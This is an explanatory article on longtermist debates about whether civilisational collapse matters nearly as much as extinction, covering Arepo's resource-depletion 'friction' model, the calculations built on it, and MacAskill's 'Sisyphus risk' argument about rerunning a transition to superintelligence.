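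These values are loosely based on how much energy different sources return for each unit of energy spent on getting it, which is a poor guide to how long a civilisation takes to develop. A source that returns 40 units for each unit spent leaves 97.5% of its output for other uses, and one that returns 10 leaves 90%. A fourfold drop in the return therefore cuts the energy left over by only about 8%. Scarcity could slow development in many other ways, but Arepo does not show how a fourfold drop in energy returns would make development take four times as long.

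With *N* at 120 years, the equation gives these chances of success:

| Annual risk *r* | This civilisation, from now | Second, friction 1.4 | Second, friction 4 | Second, friction 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

(Arepo's table has 87% instead of 89%, apparently by mistake.) Arepo's headline case is the top row with a friction of 16. The chance of success falls from 96% to 15%, so *C* is (96 − 15)/96, or about 0.84. The second civilisation's time of perils lasts 1,920 years, long enough that even a risk of one in a thousand per year makes failure very likely. The calculation assumes that the survivors will recover, so any doubt about that would make *C* higher.

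### One attempt or all of them

Arepo's calculation compares this civilisation's chance with the next one's and stops there. It can be reduced to a single line, which Arepo does not give:

*C* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*N* × (friction − 1) + 80).

The exponent is the number of extra years humanity spends in danger because of the collapse, including the 80 it must repeat. *C* passes one half, the point at which Parfit's ranking reverses, after about 690 extra years if *r* is 0.1%, 230 if it is 0.3%, and 43 if it is 1.6%. At 1.6%, repeating the 80 years is enough to reverse the ranking, even if the survivors have all the resources they could want. With *N* at 120, friction would have to reach about 6 to reverse the ranking at 0.1%, or about 2.3 at 0.3%.

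But civilisation could also recover from a second collapse. With a risk of 0.3%, an *N* of 120 and a friction of 1.4, the chance of success is 89% now and 60% for the second civilisation, so *C* is about 0.32 if only the next attempt counts. The third civilisation has a 49% chance, the fourth 36% and the fifth 24%. If every collapse leads to recovery and nothing causes extinction, the chance that all the attempts after the first collapse fail is about 8%. The survivors of the first collapse then have a 92% chance of eventual success, compared with 99% for humanity today, and *C* falls to about 0.07.

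The table shows both ways of counting, with *N* still at 120. None of these calculations except the headline case is Arepo's.

| Annual risk *r* | Friction | *C*, next attempt only | *C*, all later attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 0.12 | under 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.3% | 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 0.3% | 4 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 1.6% | 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

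The conclusion still holds in the headline case, because at a friction of 16 a third civilisation would need more than 30,000 years and has practically no chance. Later attempts make a big difference only if friction and annual risk are both fairly low. Even then, it is generous to assume that recovery is certain. With a 95% chance of recovery after each collapse, the 0.07 becomes 0.14.

Arepo's captions overstate how quickly the odds fall when friction is low. They equate the second civilisation's prospects at a friction of 4 with the fourth's at 1.4, and the second's at 16 with the fifth's at 1.4. By the formula, at a friction of 1.4 the multiplier is about 2.8 for the fourth civilisation and 4 for the fifth, and it does not reach 16 until the ninth. This undermines Arepo's suggestion that even modest friction might leave humanity with "at most one more realistic chance", at least when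 the annual risk is 0.3% or less and the journey takes 120 years.

### Salvage, ladders and slow danger

Shulman and Rodriguez have both suggested that later civilisations might have it at least as easy as this one, because of what it would leave behind. Rodriguez guessed that leftover materials would slightly more than make up for depleted resources. She estimated that together they would make rebuilding between 0.5 and 1.5 times as fast as the original development, which corresponds to a friction between 2 and 0.67. In Arepo's equation, with *r* at 0.3% and *N* at 120, that range gives a *C* between 0.45 and 0.11 for the next attempt (again, not a calculation that either of them made). Her guess is about regaining industry, though, and may not apply to the time of perils.

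Arepo replies that salvage helps only once, whereas depletion compounds with every collapse. That is true over many collapses, but the headline figure of 0.84 comes from a single one, when there would be the most to salvage. Arepo's point about timing is stronger. If survivors need more than a few centuries to recover, much of the scrap may have decayed, and Rodriguez herself thought that recovery could take thousands of years. Gathering scrap could also take a lot of work, since it would be scattered over hundreds of miles rather than concentrated in one place like the ore in a mine. Survivors may be able to copy some technology from the ruins, but they will have to invent anything beyond today's technology themselves.

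Dickens objected instead that the parable is about the wrong stage. Missing low apples make it harder to rebuild tall ladders, but people are fine once they have rebuilt them. The parable is therefore about recovery, and Arepo had set out to look beyond recovery. Arepo called this a good point and said that a later version of the essay might fix the problem. The equation avoids it because a recovered civilisation can eventually get any resource it needs, but faces added danger during the extra years this takes.

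This makes the argument depend on risk building up year by year. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, wondered whether *r* might change with friction. A society with few non-renewable resources might have to become more sustainable, and perhaps more united, which would make collapse less likely. Or leftover nuclear weapons could endanger it before it had rebuilt much else. Arepo thought it reasonable to treat the inputs as independent to begin with. But the assumption matters a great deal, because if most of the danger comes from inventing each new weapon and learning to control it, a civilisation that develops 16 times more slowly might face about the same total risk. The only remaining disadvantage would be having to repeat the 80 years since 1945, which would make *C* for the next attempt 0.08 at an annual risk of 0.1% and 0.21 at 0.3%.

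Dickens also said the conclusion depends on the numbers, and his sense was that lesser catastrophes matter less than extinction. He still wanted more work on lesser catastrophes, because a neglected problem can deserve money even if it has only a small chance of being the more important one. Arepo accepts that *r* and friction might be too low for the argument to matter, but thinks longtermists should not assume so without a much better case than anyone has made.

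### What Arepo wants longtermists to do

Arepo had already objected to drawing a sharp line between existential catastrophes and other catastrophes. Arepo now concludes that "nothing and everything is an existential risk", because survivors always keep some chance of flourishing, but each collapse can reduce that chance.

The equation implies that faster technological progress is desirable, other things being equal, and possibly even if it raises the annual risk of catastrophe. For example, if 40 dangerous years remain, cutting them to 30 improves humanity's chances as long as the annual risk rises by less than a third. Arepo adds that a civilisation that settles its fate sooner will use fewer resources, which leaves more for its successors if it fails. On this point Arepo sees longtermists moving closer to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as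 possible.

Arepo also sees an argument for global health here, since an early death wastes the resources spent raising and supporting a person. This argument is weak because people who live longer also consume more, so saving them reduces depletion only if they speed up progress enough to offset that extra consumption.

The case for conserving reusable resources is more direct. Arepo suggests limiting atmospheric carbon dioxide in ways that would survive a collapse, and finding a better use for the nutrients in sewage than pumping them into the ocean. Livestock manure may be a better place to start than sewage. According to Raniro and colleagues, manure carries 15 to 20 million tonnes of phosphorus a year, while the world's wastewater carries about 3.7 million tonnes, or 14% of annual demand.

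Arepo's main recommendation is that longtermists should work to reduce the risk of non-extinction catastrophes "almost as urgently as they do extinction risks", and perhaps more urgently if those catastrophes are more likely. Arepo exempts anyone who is confident that advanced AI will soon either kill everyone or solve humanity's other problems. For everyone else, how close the two priorities are depends heavily on friction. At an annual risk of 0.3%, and with all later attempts counted, a friction of 4 makes preventing a collapse worth about three-quarters as much as preventing extinction. With a friction of 1.4, it is worth about a fourteenth as much, so a collapse would have to be about 14 times as likely as extinction, and just as easy to prevent, to deserve the same effort.

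## MacAskill's rerun argument and the question of AI, late 2025 to 2026

Arepo concedes that the argument of *Fruit picking as an existential risk* would be irrelevant if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, arrives within little more than a decade, kills everyone if it goes wrong, and solves all of humanity's other problems if it goes well. Humanity would then have little time to collapse before AGI and nothing to make it collapse afterwards. Arepo doubts all three conditions, and thinks the case for working on other catastrophes gets stronger the less confident someone is in any of them.

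### Slow AI, survivable AI and disappointing AI

If AGI is much more than a decade away, something else could bring civilisation down first. Michael Dickens thought this was unlikely to matter more than AI and asked to see a model. Arepo replied with rough numbers. An annual collapse risk of 1% to 2% adds up to 18% to 33% over 20 years. If a collapse cut the chance of flourishing by a tenth, the expected loss would be about 2% to 3% of the future's value. Arepo considers this a bigger threat than AI on the more conservative estimates of AI risk, and a much smaller one on the most pessimistic. With the headline *C* of 0.84, the loss would be 15% to 28%. But 1% to 2% a year is near the top of the range Arepo uses elsewhere, and at 0.3% the chance of collapse in 20 years is only 6%.

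This reply has weakened since Arepo wrote it, because AI has kept advancing quickly and a wait of several decades is now harder to count on.

Arepo's other two replies still apply if AI arrives soon. The first is that AI might wreck civilisation without killing everyone, for example by setting off a nuclear launch or shutting down communications. Making society less vulnerable to nuclear war, or better at recovering from one, would then also reduce the damage AI could do. The second is that a benign AGI might only speed up business as usual, with many of the same dangers.

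William MacAskill has developed this last possibility furthest. He expects human-level AI soon, and in early 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he took seriously the idea of it arriving within three to five years. His argument is about what could go wrong after that.

### Repeating a safe transition

In a draft posted on the Forum in late 2025, MacAskill considered a catastrophe that sets civilisation's technology back at least 100 years. If this happened after humanity had safely built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the survivors' descendants would have to develop advanced AI and face the same danger again. MacAskill calls this added danger "Sisyphus risk".

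He suggests several ways this could happen. An engineered pandemic could kill nearly everyone but miss remote islands and submarine crews. An AI-driven arms race could lead to much larger nuclear arsenals and then war. People could defeat an attempted AI takeover but lose the electrical grid in the process. More speculatively, a frightened public could ban advanced AI, and a shrinking population could lose the ability to make computer chips over the following centuries.

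In MacAskill's model, each run through the time of perils ends in existential catastrophe with probability *p*. If humanity avoids that, it suffers a setback with probability *q* and otherwise reaches existential security. (The *q* in the earlier formula for *C* was something else, the survivors' prospects after recovery.) Let *E* be the probability that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe. It can do so in the current run, with probability *p*, or it can have a setback, with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, and start a new run with the same *E*. Therefore

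*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*, so *E* = *p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)*q*).

If only one setback is possible, the added risk is (1 − *p*)*qp*. MacAskill illustrates this with Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk this century is about 1 in 6, or 17%. If *q* is 10%, the added risk is 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which brings the total to 18.4%. Allowing any number of setbacks raises the total only to 18.5%.

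The proportional change is much larger for nuclear war. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war after AGI causes a setback, followed by a 10% existential risk in the second run. That adds 0.5 percentage points, raising the total to about 0.6%, six times the direct figure. The 5% is illustrative, and the added risk is proportional to it.

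Arepo commented that one of the calculators covers these concerns "pretty well" if users "mentally replace the 'multiplanetary' state with 'post-AGI'". The substitution works because a multiplanetary civilisation can still collapse in the calculators. The calculators also allow later times of perils to have worse odds than the present one, which MacAskill allows only in an extension of his basic model.

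MacAskill's model implies a value for *C*, though he does not calculate it. Suppose recovery is certain and only one setback can happen. Just after a safe transition to superintelligence, humanity's future is worth *V*. After a setback, it is worth *V* multiplied by the chance of surviving the second run, so *C* equals the risk of the second run. In MacAskill's examples, that risk is between 10% and 20%. Allowing unlimited setbacks does not change *C* if the odds stay the same, because the chance of eventual security is 1 − *qE* before a setback and 1 − *E* after it, and the second is exactly 1 − *p* times the first.

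A *C* between 0.10 and 0.20 supports Parfit's ranking, because the step from collapse to extinction is then four to nine times as large as the step from safety to collapse. With MacAskill's 95% chance of recovery, *C* rises to between 0.15 and 0.24, still well below the 0.44 of Arepo's pessimistic scenario and the headline figure of 0.84. The gap exists mainly because MacAskill treats the second run as a single gamble, while Arepo's risk builds up every year and friction multiplies the number of years.

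MacAskill expects the second run to be more dangerous than the first. He mentions depleted resources, worse government and leftover dangerous technology as possible causes. But his own reason is that present society seems on track to handle AI unusually well (which he calls a low bar), so a later society would probably do worse. If the existential risk from AI is 5% now and 20% the second time, a 10% chance of a setback adds about 2 percentage points, or 40% of the original risk.

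The date of the collapse also matters. If civilisation collapses before the first transition and the odds of a safe transition never change, survivors who recover face the same odds as humanity does today, and *C* is zero. With MacAskill's 5% and 20%, *C* is 1 − 0.80/0.95, or 0.16, compared with 0.20 after a safe transition. His argument therefore supports Arepo's concern about a collapse in the next few years only to the extent that later attempts are riskier than the first. It mainly shows that civilisation has more to lose from a collapse after a safe transition than before one.

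### Whether the danger would return

Aligned superintelligence, which does what people want, might prevent later disasters. Carl Shulman expects existential risk to fall close to zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His reasons, listed in *Time of perils*, an entry in the Forum's guide to the subject, include cheap detection of pathogens, local production that can regrow after a disruption, space settlement, and aligned AI that blocks hostile AI and enforces treaties. MacAskill replies that several rival powers might control superintelligence, and that there could be many opportunities for very large mistakes in the first few decades. Shulman's forecast also allows time for such mistakes, since the risk could take a few centuries to fall.

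A commenter made a more damaging objection by distinguishing risks that are a matter of chance from risks that are merely unknown. A fair coin that lands heads can still land tails on the next toss. But if a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which, one toss shows how every later toss will land. Alignment may be like the second coin, in that the available methods may work every time if they work at all.

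A numerical example shows how much this could matter (the numbers are not the commenter's). Suppose someone has 90% credence that the transition carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and 10% credence that it carries a 91% risk. The overall risk is 10%. If humanity gets through safely, their credence in the 91% risk falls to 1% by Bayes' theorem, and the risk of a second transition falls to 1.9%. If recovery is certain, *C* falls from 0.10 to about 0.02.

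MacAskill agreed that this reduces the rerun risk from alignment, but pointed out that it also reduces the value of alignment work today, which makes no difference if the outcome is already settled. Engineered pandemics seem to him to depend more on chance, so they become more important relative to AI. Another commenter argued that if misaligned AI is unlikely and nobody can change that, the other catastrophes become the main threats to a flourishing future. Arepo had already raised the underlying question in reply to Dickens, asking whether developing benign AI once would be strong evidence that a later civilisation would also develop it.

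The second run would also be safer if the survivors kept what the first civilisation had learned, but MacAskill is pessimistic that they would. Solid-state drives can start to lose data after a few years without power, and hard drives have mechanical parts that decay. Running an old AI system would require working chips and compatible software. Much practical knowledge of alignment exists only in the heads of a few researchers, most of whom would probably die in a collapse that killed 90% to 99% of the population.

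Tom Davidson, whom MacAskill credits with raising the issue, thinks survivors could very likely save a superintelligent AI's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. For the first couple of decades, they could run the AI on existing hardware and ask it for advice. They could then move the weights to hard drives, and later to something that lasts longer. Other commenters added that digital files are very easy to copy, that the most important insights might fit into a small book, and that later societies would have a huge economic incentive to study the ruins.

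Even if all of this were lost, a civilisation that rediscovered how to make AI capable might also rediscover how to align it, because many of today's alignment methods closely resemble the methods that make AI capable. The worst case would be survivors who remember how to build powerful AI but forget how to control it. All these replies are much stronger for a collapse that leaves some industry and computing than for one that leaves society without electricity for 1,000 years.

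### From cost to priority

In MacAskill's model, a small cut in *p* lowers *E* in proportion to 1 − *q*, and an equal cut in *q* lowers it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). If both risks are 10%, these values are 0.90 and 0.09, so cutting *p* by one percentage point lowers *E* about ten times as much as cutting *q* by one point. Cutting *q* does more only when *p*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1 − *q*, which requires a *q* above 91% if *p* is 10%.

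This compares equal cuts in percentage points, but they may not be equally hard to make. As one commenter suggested, comparing proportional cuts may be more natural, since doubling the money spent on a problem might remove a certain fraction of the risk. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 50%, cutting *p* by one point does 5.6 times as much as cutting *q* by one point. But cutting *p* by a tenth does only about 1.1 times as much as cutting *q* by a tenth, because a tenth of *p* is one point and a tenth of *q* is five.

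Priority therefore depends on *C*, how likely a collapse is, and how much a funder can do about it. In Arepo's example, a funder choosing between nuclear war and AI can reduce the probability of nuclear war by twice as much as that of extinction by AI. With a *C* of 0.51, the choice is close, because the work on nuclear war is worth only 1.02 times as much as the work on AI. With a *C* of 0.10, which is closer to MacAskill's figures, nuclear war would be the better choice only if the funder could reduce its probability by more than ten times as much as that of extinction by AI.

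MacAskill's nuclear example similarly assumes that a setback is 50 times as likely as direct extinction by nuclear war and one-tenth as bad. The setback route therefore contributes five times as much risk as direct extinction, raising the total from 0.1% to 0.6%. A longtermist who had ignored nuclear war because it would leave survivors should give it more weight. But 0.6% is still only about a seventeenth of Ord's 10% for AI, so nuclear war would deserve more money than AI only if its risk were much cheaper to reduce.

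MacAskill's practical advice also differs from Arepo's. He wants to preserve knowledge, for example by printing the main results of alignment research on acid-free paper or microfilm, and to build refuges where people could maintain advanced skills. He also sees more reason to save some charitable money for use after superintelligence. Arepo mostly proposes saving materials and speeding up progress. Paper records could help with both problems, since they would also shorten the time survivors need to redevelop industry.

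### The wider move away from extinction

In January 2026 MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued against the exclusive focus on existential risk on different grounds. They criticised Bostrom's maxipok rule in a piece for Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works. They say the rule makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either extremely good or almost worthless and nothing people do can produce anything in between. They call this assumption Dichotomy.

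They give an example where maxipok leads to the worse choice. A world government would reduce this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero, but would also make the future 5% less valuable by locking in more authoritarian control. Someone following maxipok would choose the government, because only the first effect matters under that rule. But if a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with the government and 99 without it.

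One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover the best way to live. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could deliberately avoid learning it. A second defence is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so that only a future devoted to it counts for much. They are agnostic about that claim, but note that different groups could divide up space. The value of the future could then be any fraction of the maximum, depending on how much space each group controlled. They want longtermists to influence the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become permanent this century.

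None of this depends on collapse or depleted resources. Arepo's calculators assume something very close to Dichotomy, since they count only interstellar futures and value them all equally. If MacAskill and Assadi are right, *C* also depends on what kind of civilisation the survivors' descendants would spread to other stars. In his draft on setbacks, MacAskill suspected this effect could be at least as large as the effect on existential risk, but wasn't sure of its direction. Present society may be unusually liberal and democratic, in which case its replacement would probably be worse and *C* would be higher.

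By May 2026 the change in priorities was noticeable enough that Michelle Hutchinson (2026) tried to explain it in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* She described a shift towards risks such as extreme concentration of power and gave several reasons for it. Alignment looks more promising than many people expected. AI is advancing slowly enough for some people to plan how to seize control of it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. The US government also seems unusually hostile to safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers.

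Hutchinson was only partly convinced, because she thought the effects of most attempts to change the distant future fade within years or centuries, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. She also worried that longtermists were being swayed by popular concerns, since far more people care about concentrated power than about humanity's prospects trillions of years from now.

MacAskill answered that extinction in the relevant sense is very unlikely. Among worlds where AI takes power, he expects the human species to continue in most and AI to spread to the stars in essentially all. He thinks another technological species would probably evolve if a pandemic killed everyone. He gave a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 prevents Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation.

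MacAskill's 1% is hard to reconcile with Arepo's numbers. Even Arepo's lowest annual risk, 0.1%, gives about a 7% chance of collapse by 2100 if the danger lasts that long. *C* would have to be below about 0.14 to stay within the 1%, unless another species would usually succeed where the survivors failed.

Arepo joined the same discussion and again based the case on entropy, the gradual scattering of usable resources. Arepo argued that other things besides extinction have predictable long-term effects, and that the harm from lesser catastrophes should not be treated as negligible just because it is hard to measure. This partly answers Hutchinson's worry about fading effects, because a new government can reverse its predecessor's policies but cannot restore burned coal. The effect on humanity's prospects could still fade if later civilisations found good enough substitutes.
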